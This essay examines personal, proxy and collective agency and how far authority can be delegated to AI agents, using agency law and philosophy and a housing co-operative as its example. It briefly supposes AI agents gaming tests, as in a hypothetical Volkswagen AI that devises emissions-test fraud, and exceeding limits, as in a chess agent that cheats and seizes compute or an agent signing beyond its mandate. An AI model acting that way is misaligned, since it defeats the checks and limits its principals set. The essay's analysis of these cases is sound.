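# Personal, Delegated and Collective Agency, and How Much Autonomy to Delegate to Automated Systems

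## Three ways of acting, and what it means to delegate

Agency is the capacity to bring things about by acting. People exercise it alone, through others who act for them, and together with others. Acting through others has long been common. Patients let a doctor choose the anaesthetic, for example, and sellers let a broker bargain for them. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by taking actions, such as sending messages or running code. A firm or household can now give one a task that would once have gone to an employee or a broker. People disagree about whether this is delegation in the traditional sense, and about how far it should go.

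The division into three forms comes from Albert Bandura, a Canadian-born psychologist at Stanford University. *Self-efficacy mechanism in human agency* (Bandura, 1982) already discussed personal control, proxy control and collective efficacy together. He returned to these ideas in his 1997 book *Self-Efficacy: The Exercise of Control*, and was still using the three forms in 2018. *Agency*, a short statement on his website, defines agency as the human capability to influence one's own functioning and the course of events by one's actions. Bandura holds that people exercise agency through four functions: they form intentions, which include plans for realising them; they set goals and foresee likely outcomes; they regulate their own conduct; and they examine themselves, asking whether they are capable of doing something and whether it is worth doing. A thermostat influences the course of events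 in a building but performs none of these functions.

Suppose a housing co-operative of 40 households has a heating contract that is about to run out. A member whose radiator is cold bleeds it herself, which is direct personal agency because no other agent comes between her and the result. She cannot negotiate a supply contract for the whole building on her own, so the co-operative appoints a manager to do it and limits what he may spend. This is delegated agency, which Bandura calls proxy agency, in which people influence others who have the resources, knowledge and means to act on their behalf. Before appointing the manager, the members had to meet and vote on what they wanted. This is collective agency, in which people pool their knowledge and resources and act together.

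For Bandura, proxy agency belongs to the person who gets someone else to act. AI researchers who borrow his terms sometimes reverse this meaning. *Investigating Agency of LLMs in Human-AI Collaboration Tasks* (Sharma, Rao and colleagues, 2023) defines proxy agency as acting on behalf of someone else, so the manager has it, not the members. Bandura's concept is also broader than delegation. A tenant who petitions the city council for cheaper heat is exercising proxy agency, since she is trying to get people with power to use it for her, but she has not authorised the council to do anything, as she would have to if she were delegating a contract.

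### Why people turn to proxies, and what it costs them

Bandura gives two reasons. The first is that people often lack control themselves. No member of the co-operative can bind the other 39 households or set the price of gas. The second is that people who could take control sometimes would rather not. Skills take long hours to acquire and more to maintain, and whoever exercises control also carries the responsibility, stress and risk. In *Social cognitive theory* (1999), Bandura writes that "all too often" people surrender control to intermediaries to escape these burdens.

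Bandura had made this argument at more length in his 1982 article. Laboratory studies in his field had found that people prefer to have control over unpleasant events, but control in those studies took only a simple response that required no skill or effort and carried no risk. Bandura objected that control is seldom so easy or safe outside the laboratory. His example is a company president, who holds a great deal of power and answers personally when a decision goes wrong. He also drew on experiments by Miller and her associates. People whom the experimenters had led to believe that they coped better than others handled a threat themselves, while people who believed that they coped worse readily handed control to someone else. Those who handed it over were protected without the work and worry of handling the threat themselves. Their choices depended on how skilled they believed they were,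 which may differ from how skilled they actually were, so some people who delegate may be underrating themselves.

Relying on a proxy has two drawbacks, on Bandura's account. It restricts a person's own efficacy, meaning her ability to produce results and her belief that she can. It also gives her only a "vulnerable security", because it rests on someone else's competence and goodwill. These drawbacks reinforce each other. People who doubt their ability turn to a proxy, and because the proxy does the work, they miss chances to build the skill and have better grounds for doubt next time. In the co-operative, ten years of relying on managers could leave nobody who can read a tariff table. Members would then also be unable to tell whether the manager is any good, since they would need to read the tables to check.

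The experiments Bandura cites show people yielding control, but he infers the later loss of skill from them, and some evidence points the other way. *Self-Efficacy, Proxy Efficacy, Media Literacy, and Official Media Use in COVID-19 Pandemic* reviews earlier studies of "proxy efficacy", a person's confidence that she can get a proxy to do what she wants. In these studies, people with more proxy efficacy also had more confidence in themselves. Gym members who believed they could influence their instructor had more confidence in their own abilities and took part in more classes, and something similar held for people looking for political information. But a gym member still does the exercise herself, and Bandura's loop depends on her not doing it. The harms he describes are probably greatest where the proxy replaces the principal's effort, and slight or absent where the proxy supports it.

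The same distinction seems to appear in work on AI. *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost* (2025) applies Bandura's theory to AI-assisted writing and describes a study of email in which participants reported a greater loss of personal agency when the AI drafted the whole message than when it made specific suggestions at their request. In *The convergence paradox*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) treat reliance on generative AI as a case of proxy agency. They argue that a user who sees everyone's AI output converging on one template may grow more confident that she can produce competent work with the tool, but also feel less like the author of that work and put less effort into departing from the template. Their analysis is conceptual and presents no new data, but they cite surveys of knowledge workers that found greater confidence in AI goes with less critical engagement.

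### Acting together without a group mind

Bandura's account of collective agency rests on collective efficacy, his term for the members' shared belief in their power to produce results together. He considers collective efficacy a property of the group, but says there is no group mind that has it.

The first claim is that one cannot work out a group's efficacy by adding up each member's beliefs about herself, because group performance depends on how members interact and co-ordinate. Forty competent householders may each be sure of running their own affairs, yet all reasonably doubt that they could agree on a shared boiler. The second claim is that it is people who do the believing and the acting, "acting collectively on a shared belief", as Bandura puts it. The two claims are consistent if the group-level property is a fact about how the members relate to one another. This reading leaves open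 whether an organised body such as a company could hold aims that none of its members holds. Philosophical theories of shared intention and group agents start from that question.

He reports that groups with stronger collective efficacy achieve more, and that the finding recurs in schools, businesses and athletic teams. But success also leads groups to believe in themselves, so their efficacy may be partly a result of their achievements. Bandura argued in 1982 that complex technologies and layers of bureaucracy weaken collective efficacy, because most people neither understand them nor expect to influence them, and so "grudgingly relinquish control to technical specialists and to public officials". Relying on proxies can thus weaken a group's capacity to act together as well as a person's capacity to act alone. For example, members of a co-operative who leave everything to its manager may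 stop attending meetings.

### Principal, proxy and mandate

The vocabulary of delegation comes mostly from law and economics. A proxy is someone or something that acts on behalf of a person or group, called the principal. Authorisation is the act by which the principal gives the proxy standing to act for it. The mandate is the range of actions the authorisation allows, with any conditions, and discretion covers the choices within the mandate that the principal leaves to the proxy.

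In the co-operative, the 40 households together are the principal, and the manager is their proxy, authorised by their vote. Suppose his mandate is to find a heating supplier and sign a contract for at most 60,000 euros a year and at most three years. He then has discretion over which supplier to choose, whether to fix the price and when to sign. If he signs for 75,000, he goes outside his mandate and acts without authority. If he signs for 58,000 with a supplier who repairs boilers quickly, although another firm offered 52,000, he has used his discretion, perhaps badly, but he still had the authority to sign, even though the members might be just as cross.

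*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that take the initiative, puts the mandate at the centre because it keeps delegated agency from turning into unbounded autonomy. The paper measures agency loss, the shortfall that a principal suffers by acting through another, against what the principal authorised. If the members would all have liked a supplier of renewable heat but never thought to mention it, a manager who signs for gas causes no agency loss by this measure, but would cause a good deal if it were measured against what the members wanted.

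Authority also differs from reliance. The manager might rely completely on an AI agent to compare tariffs but give it no power to sign, or give it the power to sign without good grounds for relying on it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) draws this distinction and adds that someone who keeps the final choice over whether to use something an AI has produced does not thereby control the action it carries out. For example, a manager who approves a 30-page contract without noticing the clause that renews it automatically has made the final decision but has had little control over what he has just done.

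These definitions allow a non-human proxy, but Bandura's proxies were all humans or institutions staffed by humans. *Agentivism* (2026), which builds a theory of learning on his three forms of agency, identifies the non-human proxy as its main departure from him. A generative system can produce content, recommend actions and shape the order in which a person thinks about a task, but the norms of authorship and responsibility that bind a human intermediary do not apply to it. The theories of proxy action by the philosophers Ludwig and Garcia-Godinez bear on whether something outside those norms can be authorised at all.

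### Two senses of autonomy

Personal autonomy means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. System autonomy is the degree to which an automated system chooses and acts without human intervention. The two are quite different, since a system can run for a week without anyone touching it and still have no values of its own.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) uses "autonomy" for how far an AI agent's designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes this from agency, which has more to do with what the agent can change in the world through its tools. The two can vary separately. For example, an agent that has access to the co-operative's bank account but asks before every payment has a lot of agency and little autonomy, while one that can only read web pages, but does so all night unsupervised, has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

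Research on robots shows how the two senses of autonomy get confused. According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, researchers in that field who have defined autonomy precisely over the past two decades have mostly meant a single scale of human involvement, whereas philosophy, law and medicine have much richer notions of human autonomy. In the paper's example, people hesitate to start interacting with a robot. A researcher who thinks of autonomy as a lack of user control will attribute this to the loss of control, while one who thinks of it as a sophisticated mental faculty will say that the robot's intelligence is threatening.

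*Prolegomena to a White Paper on an Ethical Framework* argues that the agency people enjoy and the agency they delegate to autonomous systems are "not zero-sum", so a machine can gain autonomy without a person losing it. It adds that thoughtful development of AI could multiply what people are able to do. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (2021) says that social robots could enhance human autonomy but could also inhibit or disrespect it. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, lists as a separate risk that people who delegate key decisions could come to feel disempowered, lose the ability to shape a fulfilling life, or become mentally enfeebled.

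In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and June 2025, using diaries, interviews and visits to homes and offices. Participants most often reported a stronger sense of agency. A father in Singapore had not known what to ask about support services for his autistic son. After using a chatbot, he felt able to judge the clinicians' expertise and no longer felt out of control. Many of the same people were also uneasy. An American who was delighted with how AI helped his data analysis caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum, and worried that he was "getting dumb". Fewer people felt better able to deal with large institutions than felt better able to get tasks done, and hardly anyone felt more able to influence how AI would affect society.

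These findings are self-reports from users recruited because they relied heavily on AI, and several of the researchers work for Google, which sells such systems. The researchers warn that a boost to perceived agency may not become lasting capacity. Consistent with Bandura's account, the participants with the least stable lives, short of money or of people to turn to, set the fewest limits on their use and reported the largest gains. They would also be the worst placed if the help failed or changed. The systems were chatbots, which advised while the person acted, and the possible gains and losses are both larger when the system also acts.

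In the co-operative, an AI agent with wide latitude might spare a member three evenings of reading tariffs. She can spend that time as she likes, so her personal autonomy has, if anything, grown. With the same latitude, the agent might commit her to a contract that lets the supplier set the temperature of her flat from October to April, which would reduce her autonomy. The system could have the same amount of autonomy in both cases. The effect on her autonomy depends on which decision the system's autonomy covers, how much that decision matters to her way of living, and whether she can regain control of it.

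### From the vote to the signature

Suppose the manager, who has other buildings to look after, hands the negotiation to an AI agent. It writes to suppliers, compares offers, bargains, and signs a contract. Arranging the co-operative's heating has then involved all three forms of agency.

| Step | Who acts | Form of agency |
|---|---|---|
| A member bleeds her own radiator | The member | Personal |
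| The members vote to change supplier and appoint a manager | The members together | Collective |
| A member who is away has a neighbour cast her vote | The neighbour, for her | Delegated, inside a collective act |
| The manager looks for a supplier within his limit | The manager, for the co-operative | Delegated, resting on a collective act |
| The AI agent negotiates and signs | Disputed | Delegated a second time, if a system can be a proxy |

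Delegated and collective agency can each form part of the other. The manager's delegated agency rests on a collective decision, and the absent member's delegated vote is part of one. An AI system could also represent a member in a collective decision. *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (2025) models groups whose members each have an AI representative, and examines how people would choose what to reveal to it about their preferences. A member who wants a warm building might tell her representative that she wants a hot one, because she expects the others to lower the temperature the group settles on. Each layer also adds a point where the mandate can become unclear. The members authorised the manager, but their vote may never have settled whether he could pass on the power to sign.

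The main views disagree about the last row of the table, and specifically about who acts when the AI agent signs. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues against theorists who hold that an AI system acts autonomously in pursuing a delegated task, even though it did not select the goal. According to the paper, pressing start sets off a compulsory cycle that the system cannot oppose, so its behaviour, however adaptive, is the automatic execution of somebody's input. Bandura might well have agreed. In 1999 he complained that computer models of the mind turned people into "mere automatons" by leaving out consciousness and the capability of decision, so he evidently thought that agency needed both. Engineers use a less demanding standard. Sharma and colleagues score a language model's agency by the preferences it expresses in conversation, the reasons it gives and whether it sticks to them under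 pressure, and find that people perceive models that score higher as more agentive. That finding is about perception, and it does not settle whether the signature on the heating contract is the manager's act, performed with an elaborate tool, the act of a new representative of the co-operative, or something that people and system do as a group.

The views also differ on how much to leave to the agent, which involves several separate judgements. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much of the work an AI should do, how closely people should stay involved, how far the AI should lead, and who should have authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake, however well the AI would do them. A member of the co-operative might want the agent to compare all the offers but leave the choice to her, while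 a neighbour who enjoys haggling might want the opposite. The 40 households need to decide which of the supplier, the price, the length of the contract and the signature they should leave to the agent, and which they should keep.

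## The view that the system is an instrument and its user acts

On one view, the manager signs the heating contract, using a tool that works while he is elsewhere, just as a trapper can catch a fox while asleep. The only delegation is from the members to the manager. His use of the AI agent is personal agency at a distance, or corporate agency if a company runs the system. He needs no permission to delegate his power to sign, because he has not delegated it, though the members may still ask whether he was wise to use that tool.

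### What a machine lacks

People who take on a task for someone else agree to do it, and they usually have something to lose if they do it badly. Supporters of the instrument view argue that neither is true of a machine.

Desai and Riedl (2026) point out in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that, in American law, the relationship between a principal and an agent who acts for them exists only if both agree to it. One person may build a piece of software and another launch it, but the software never agrees to act for either of them. The law also deters human agents from exceeding their authority, since those who do may lose their pay, become personally liable for the deal or owe punitive damages. Software does not fear these penalties. Developers train language models with numerical scores, and a low score can look like a punishment, but Desai and Riedl think it is probably a mistake to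 read it as one.

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, gives a more general account of why sanctions matter. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, an address to a conference on autonomous agents in Cyprus, Bryson (2026) complained that ordinary users "blithely give password and credit card control to systems no one has validated". She accepts the word "agent", which her slides apply to any vector of change, including chemical agents. She defines responsibility more narrowly, as something that the moral agents of a society assign to one another to uphold that society, so it holds only between peers, and robots are not peers. She says that trust, which means leaving someone free to let you down, also holds only between peers. On this account the manager can rely on an AI agent but cannot trust it.

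Bryson sorts entities by whether they can know and carry out the law and whether they are unique and vulnerable. Most humans and many corporations meet both conditions. A shell company can comply with the law but has little to lose, and she puts intelligent legal systems in the same class. Fining an AI agent would presumably be as ineffective as fining a shell company, since the owner could delete the agent and start another. She accepts that an AI system could be built to suffer an irreplaceable loss, but she considers this bad design (her example is a system with no autosave) and holds that people ought to build AI to which they owe nothing. Her position is therefore partly a claim about how engineers should build AI, and it would be harder to defend if they built it differently.

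Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, give the machine a larger role. They attribute causal agency to an alarm clock that signals it is time to leave, and intentional agency to a person who says so, because her intention starts the chain of causes. When people act with technology, they argue, the user who commissions an artefact, the designer who makes it and the artefact itself produce the result together. They call this triadic agency, but hold that only those with intentions are responsible for the result.

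Johnson and Verdicchio use the example of the Volkswagen emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company's diesel cars contained software that cut emissions only when it detected a test. On the road, emissions could reach 40 times the legal limit. Managers said that the engineers had done it on their own, but the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers feared to report failure. Nobody blamed the software. Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen has replaced the engineers with an advanced AI. Managers tell it to pass the test without making the car more expensive, and it devises the same trick. Johnson and Verdicchio still do not blame the AI. They ask what the managers were thinking when they gave it that goal, and then what its builders were thinking. The managers might have asked for a system that solved problems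 whether or not the solutions were legal. The builders might have neglected to ask whether legal requirements would apply.

This tracing always ends with a human, however long the chain. Johnson and Verdicchio defend stopping there on the practical ground that responsibility is a way to get people to behave well, so it belongs with those who can make bad outcomes less likely. They also claim that computation and intention are different kinds of thing, but admit that they have no decisive evidence against the theory that a computer could have mental states. The practical argument is stronger because it does not depend on settling that dispute. It assumes only that holding a machine responsible would not make anyone more careful.

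### How the law treats programs as tools

American law reached a similar position before AI agents existed. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of the common law, treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it. DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. A program can be neither principal nor agent because it is not a person that can hold rights and owe obligations. Its ability matters little. A child with a minimum of understanding can act as an agent, and can even bind an adult to a contract that would not bind the child, but a much more capable program would still not qualify. The rule is a decision about legal status, and it does not show that machines never act in the philosopher's sense.

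This view matters in practice when something goes wrong. An employer is not liable for an injury an employee causes while on a "frolic" of her own, outside the scope of her job. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable, even if neither its designer nor its user anticipated the malfunction. The manager therefore has fewer excuses if the system is his tool than if it were his employee.

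The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 applies the same idea to contracts. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted it. The Act calls a program that starts or answers transactions without human review an "electronic agent", but treats it as a tool of its user. Two such programs can make a binding contract even if no individual knew what the programs were doing or read the terms. The intention a contract requires comes from how people program and use the machine. The drafters assumed that programs would stay within preset instructions. They also thought that machines might one day learn from experience and devise new instructions, and they left courts free to reinterpret the definition if that happened. AI agents built on language models look much like the machines they had in mind.

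The international rules are newer. In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a text for states to enact, which covers contracts made with AI (UN Information Service, 2024). Under the model law, the parties may agree on a procedure for deciding whose action an automated action is. If they have not, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny the attribution. If the AI agent signs for 75,000 euros when the limit was 60,000, the starting point is that the signature counts as its user's. Other law still decides what follows from that. Because legislatures may take years to act, UNCITRAL and the European Law Institute (ELI) have begun drafting terms that firms can put into their own contracts, according to *ELI Model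 Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a civil tribunal in British Columbia, is the best-known dispute of this kind. As Desai and Riedl recount it, the airline's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that a discount was available, and the airline refused to pay. The airline argued, in essence, that it could not be liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", but the tribunal rejected this defence. The ruling shows that a company cannot disown what its chatbot tells customers, but it does not prove that the chatbot was a tool. Companies are often responsible for what their human staff tell customers too, so someone who saw the chatbot as a representative could have reached the same result.

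The two ideas give different results when a system goes beyond its instructions. Rida (2025), in *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, describes an AI agent in European law as a technical means of expressing someone's will, which sounds like a tool. Yet she also writes that the agent's acts bind the user only within the mandate, unless the other side had reason to believe that the agent had authority. On that reading, the co-operative might escape the contract for 75,000 euros and pursue the company that supplied the system. But a tool such as a typewriter has no mandate to exceed, so Rida is protecting the user with a rule from the law of representatives while denying that the system is a representative.

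Rida expected the first court cases to show where helping consumers turns into manipulating them. One lawsuit she mentions, however, concerns access to a website. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's Comet agent had improperly entered customers' accounts and passed off automated browsing as human. Perplexity disputed this. A court could rule on these allegations without deciding whether a purchase by an AI agent binds the customer.

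### Delegating what one can foresee and own

Although none of the writers formulates it as a rule, these arguments imply that a deployer may delegate only what it can foresee and is willing to take responsibility for. Foreseeing here means knowing the range of things the system might do and how bad the worst of them would be. The deployer need not predict every step, since that standard would rule out using even a satnav. Johnson and Verdicchio suggest that people who give goals to AI without setting adequate boundaries on its behaviour may be negligent.

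Some of those boundaries can lie outside the system. Desai and Riedl point out that an AI agent buys from online shops through application programming interfaces, the fixed sets of requests that a seller's computers will accept, so it cannot buy anything unless the seller's system accepts the request. They believe such controls could restrict software more tightly than human agents, whom the law restrains mainly through fear of liability. The manager could likewise have the bank refuse any payment above 60,000 euros. Such limits work well for payments but less well for language, because an email system will deliver a rash promise to a supplier as readily as a polite enquiry.

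Being willing to take responsibility for the results is a separate condition. Desai and Riedl cite a newspaper report about an entrepreneur who used AI tools to set up his sales site, generate advertisements and handle customer service. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them, and he kept testing it to prevent more errors. He met both conditions. A firm that knows its chatbot will misquote one price in a thousand, and leaves customers to bear the loss, meets only the first. The manager of the co-operative is in a more awkward position because he would be risking money that belongs to 40 households.

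### Is choosing an unpredictable tool enough?

Unlike a hammer, an AI agent may choose means that its user never considered. In Desai and Riedl's own chess example, a program that can only see the board and move the pieces will try to win by playing chess, but one with wider powers might distract its opponent, make illegal moves while he is looking away, or seize extra computing power. They accept that agents built on language models seem to have no discrete limits on the actions they can generate. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin raises a similar worry in *Agentic commerce*, which asks whether the user's intention can extend to terms that an AI sets by its own "judgement". It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to an algorithm do not show the intent that a contractual promise needs.

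Defenders of the instrument view can reply that using an unpredictable tool is itself a choice. Someone who signs a blank cheque knows that somebody will fill in a sum, even if he does not know how much. The managers in the hypothetical Volkswagen case never thought of the trick with the test, but they chose to give a goal to a system that might find such a trick.

This reply works better for responsibility than for action. Running a risk of fraud is different from committing fraud, and Johnson and Verdicchio themselves say that what people answer for depends on what they intended. If the AI agent accepts terms that the manager would have refused, "he signed it" may fairly describe the legal result, but what he did himself was take a risk with the co-operative's money. The reply also assumes that he knew the tool was unpredictable. The users in Bryson's complaint, who handed over their passwords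 to unvalidated systems, may not have known this, so it is hard to say that they chose the risk. The company that sold them the system may then be more responsible, or nobody may be clearly responsible, which is how responsibility gaps arise.

The limit is also strictest where delegation would be most useful. Kropp and Renner, in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, quote the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's observation that the more empowered software agents are, and the more able to pursue their own interests, the less reliable they become. An agent free to find suppliers nobody has heard of and invent its own bargaining tactics would save the manager the most work, but he would be least able to foresee what it would do. This is a drawback of the view, though perhaps an acceptable one.

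In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) object to the denial of machine agency. They dispute Johnson and Verdicchio's earlier claim that designers control how computational artefacts behave, arguing that machine-learning systems are not fully under human control even when they contain no bugs. They treat agency as a matter of degree, which increases as users specify less about how to reach a goal, and as the system affects the world more directly without a human in between, acts more as if it were pursuing an objective, and plans further ahead. A search engine has little agency because its user still types the queries, picks the papers and writes the review, while a system that takes a topic and returns a finished literature review has more. Chan and colleagues warn that people who rule out machine agency altogether will not be able to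 recognise when they are giving up their own.

They also cite research on emergencies in which people followed robots into further danger. They think people did this because they attributed the robot's agency to designers they assumed were capable and responsible. If that is right, seeing a machine as an extension of competent humans can make people less careful. Bryson worries about the opposite error, seeing machines as persons. She argues that companies profit from this tendency, and that AI, which she calls a corporate output, often serves to blur accountability. Her slides include a pilot study in which making a humanoid robot's workings visible improved people's understanding of it and made it seem less autonomous and more under human control. The study was small and measured impressions, and people can feel in control of a system when they are not.

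Bryson disagrees with Chan and colleagues less about blame than about what people will overlook. Chan and colleagues insist that attributing agency to a system shifts no moral responsibility onto it, and they compare the humans behind it to employers who are liable for negligent hiring. They also offer a way to notice a gradual loss of control, which the reply about choosing an unpredictable tool does not address. The manager may read every draft contract in March, skim them in June and stop opening them by October, without ever deciding to let the system run the negotiations. Saying that each contract was his act would be correct, but it would not tell him what had changed. He would find out by asking whether he now states only a goal where he used to specify the steps, and whether anyone still checks a message before it reaches the supplier. He can ask both questions while still regarding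 the system as a tool.

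## The view that the system acts as an authorised representative

On a second view, the AI agent represents the co-operative much as an estate agent represents someone selling a house. When the system signs, the co-operative enters into the contract, because the members authorised the manager and he authorised the system. On this view, a signature for 75,000 euros might not bind the members at all, and the manager would also need the power to appoint representatives.

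### Authors and actors

In *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes took his terms for representation from the theatre, where the Latin *persona* meant an actor's disguise or mask. He defines a person as anyone whose words or actions count either as his own or as representing those of another. If the other owns what the representative says and does, the representative is the actor, the owner is the author, and the actor acts by authority. An agreement the actor makes by authority binds the author as firmly as if the author had made it himself, but one that exceeds the actor's authority does not. Anyone who deals with an actor without knowing what authority he has does so at his own risk.

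Hobbes thought that almost anything could have a representative. A rector can act for a church, and an overseer for a bridge. But bridges, children and people who have lost their reason cannot be authors, which is Hobbes's term for those who give a representative authority. The authority has to come from whoever owns or governs them. Hobbes excluded them only as authors, and had no reason to ask whether a thing could represent a person, which is closer to what the manager wants from his AI agent.

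### From the spokesperson's words to the group's announcement

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, explains how one party's act can count as another's. His simplest case is a group whose members unanimously choose a spokesperson and give her a message to deliver. When she delivers it, her words count as the group's announcement.

Ludwig first explains the spokesperson's role using what he calls status functions. Something can serve a status function in a social transaction only if the parties accept that it is to serve that function. A wooden piece is a king in chess because both players treat it as one, and a 20-dollar bill is money because people accept it as money. Some status functions belong to agents, such as judges and police officers, who fulfil them by exercising their own agency. Ludwig calls these status roles, and being a spokesperson is one.

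The group gives the spokesperson this role by appointing her, and it determines which of her words count as its announcement by supplying the message. If she adds a remark about the weather, the group has not announced it. The group also needs at least a tacit agreement with its audience about who speaks for it and when, because journalists who take her for a passer-by will not hear an announcement. When these conditions are met, her speaking in the role counts as the group's announcement and commits the group to act accordingly.

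Ludwig holds that the members are agents of the announcement, even though only the spokesperson speaks, and that she "merely takes the last step". The members' authorisation helps to cause the announcement. It is also part of what makes the event an announcement, just as each person in a ring around a house is part of what surrounds it.

English often has separate verbs for the last step of an action and the whole action. At the closing of a house sale, a proxy signs the documents, but the owner sells the house. On Ludwig's account, signing and contracting are also different acts and can have different agents. Both the AI agent and the co-operative could therefore have acted when the heating contract was signed, the AI agent by signing it and the co-operative by buying the heat.

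### Acting without intending the details

Most proxies have more freedom than this spokesperson. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney over his investments and letting her use her own judgement. When she buys shares in his name, he counts as buying them, and he is intentionally investing through her. But he does not intentionally buy those particular shares, since he may never have heard of the company. A club that leaves hiring to its president is in the same position. When the president hires John Smith, the club hires John Smith, but the members intended only to hire office staff. They may not even know that their club has acted.

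This also better describes a case that was awkward for the instrument view, in which the AI agent accepts terms the manager would have refused. The co-operative buys heat intentionally and accepts the unwelcome clause unintentionally, but both acts are its own. The drawback is that as the members grant the agent more discretion, they intend less of what they do through it.

Proxies can appoint further proxies, provided that the principal and the people they deal with recognise the arrangement. A legislature acts for the citizens and can let its committees decide which bills it will vote on. With each further appointment, the citizens are more removed from what happens and intend less of it. Ludwig maintains that they are still agents of it, because the later appointments derive from the first. He says the same of people who join afterwards. A household that buys a flat in the co-operative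 next year accepts the manager's powers by becoming a member, as people accept contracts without reading the small print. This authorisation is rather weak, particularly if the newcomers do not know that software does the buying.

The chain of authorisation must still start with the principal. Ludwig denies that a guardian appointed by a court to manage a child's assets is the child's proxy, even if everyone accepts what she does in the child's name, because the child did not authorise her. People say that the guardian sells the shares for the child, not that the child sells them. Similarly, if a landlord installed software to bargain for his tenants without asking them, it might get them a good price, but they would not be acting through it.

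### What a principal can hand over

Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, builds on Ludwig's account and sets stricter conditions. He analyses a proxy action as two events, in which the principal intentionally authorises the proxy and the proxy intentionally carries out the action. Proxy agency therefore differs from individual agency, which requires only one agent. It also differs from group agency. A woman and her estate agent both take part in selling her house, but they are not members of a group as two footballers in a team are. The estate agent takes part because the woman authorised him. On this account, states and companies can act only through proxies, who may or may not be their members.

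Authorisation transfers a capacity that the principal already has, so a principal can authorise only what it may do itself. Nobody can authorise an estate agent to sell someone else's house. According to Garcia-Godinez, nobody can kill by proxy either. A mafia boss can order a killing, but he has no right to kill that he could transfer. Likewise, the members of the co-operative cannot authorise an AI agent to break into a supplier's computers to see its lowest price, because they may not do that themselves.

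The principal is the author of what the proxy does only if the proxy stays within the power it was given. Garcia-Godinez describes a company that authorises its spokesperson to announce a new policy without specifying the words. If she uses derogatory language, the company has announced a policy, but the insults may not be the company's. So whether an act belongs to the principal can depend on how one describes it, and he admits that it is often hard to establish what a principal intended. If the proxy exceeds its power, it becomes the author, which also affects who has to pay for any damage.

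Garcia-Godinez distinguishes this power from permission. Permission makes an act acceptable. For example, a member who lets a plumber into her flat permits him to be there, but does not enable him to sell the flat. Power allows a proxy to do what only the principal could otherwise do, such as make a binding commitment in the principal's name. This distinction is easy to miss with software, because a password gives access to everything it protects. A manager who connects an AI agent to the co-operative's email has permitted it to send messages and made it technically capable of promising anything in them, but he has not yet given it the power to bind the members.

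### Surrogates, agency law and mandates

Philosophers compared computers to human representatives well before AI agents could sign contracts. In *Computers as Surrogate Agents* (2008), Deborah Johnson and Thomas Powers likened computer systems to lawyers, accountants and others who pursue a client's interests. A computer has no interests of its own, but people can still judge how well it serves its user's interests. Johnson and Verdicchio later argued that only beings with intentions are responsible for results. The two positions are compatible because a surrogate can do a job badly without being responsible for the result.

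Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the law of agency and the economics of delegation. Because American law classes programs as instruments, he takes from agency law mainly an analysis of the problems and some principles for tackling them. In his main example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction leaves open which platform the agent may use, what transactions it may enter into, which customers it may target and how it may market to them.

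Human agents often get incomplete instructions, and the law has rules for handling them. An agent must reasonably interpret what the principal wants done, and must sometimes ask. He also owes a fiduciary duty of loyalty, which requires him to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. This duty guides how he reads unclear instructions, so the principal need not list every abuse she wants to rule out. Kolt expects AI agents to need comparable rules, since their instructions will always be incomplete.

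Garcia-Godinez, by contrast, denies that a proxy as such has to serve the principal's best interests. A proxy is obliged to carry out the authorised action, which may not benefit the principal. If he is right, the members can use a theory of proxies to determine whose act the heating contract is, but they would need another basis for expecting loyalty, such as a statute or their contract with the company that supplies the agent.

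Garcia-Godinez and the common law also start from opposite assumptions about whether a representative may appoint another. For Garcia-Godinez, a proxy may do so unless the power it received excludes this, expressly or by implication. Under the common law, as Kolt describes it, an agent generally may not, unless he reasonably believes that the principal consents or cannot reach her in an emergency. The members of the co-operative never settled whether the manager could pass on his power to sign. On Garcia-Godinez's assumption he probably could, whereas the common law would have required him to ask them unless he had good reason to think they agreed. The same question arises if the AI agent recruits helpers. AutoGPT, a rudimentary AI agent from 2023, could already create further agents to carry out parts of its task.

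More recent theoretical work treats the mandate as something a system can store and apply. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a mandate is a record of goals, scope, duration, risk tolerance and constraints, which the principal creates by an act of authorisation and can revoke. Even a thermostat's temperature setting counts as a mandate, which makes the thermostat a "delegated system". To be a delegated agent, a system must also meet the paper's conditions for agency.

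On the same account, an instruction must come from an authorised source, tell the agent to act, and call for action now. A supplier is not an authorised source, so the agent should treat a supplier's email demanding a signature by midnight as evidence to weigh. Even a genuine instruction does not widen the mandate. If the manager writes "just get it signed" while the limit is 60,000 euros, the agent still may not sign for 75,000. To raise the limit, someone with the authority to do so must amend the mandate through the same kind of act that created it.

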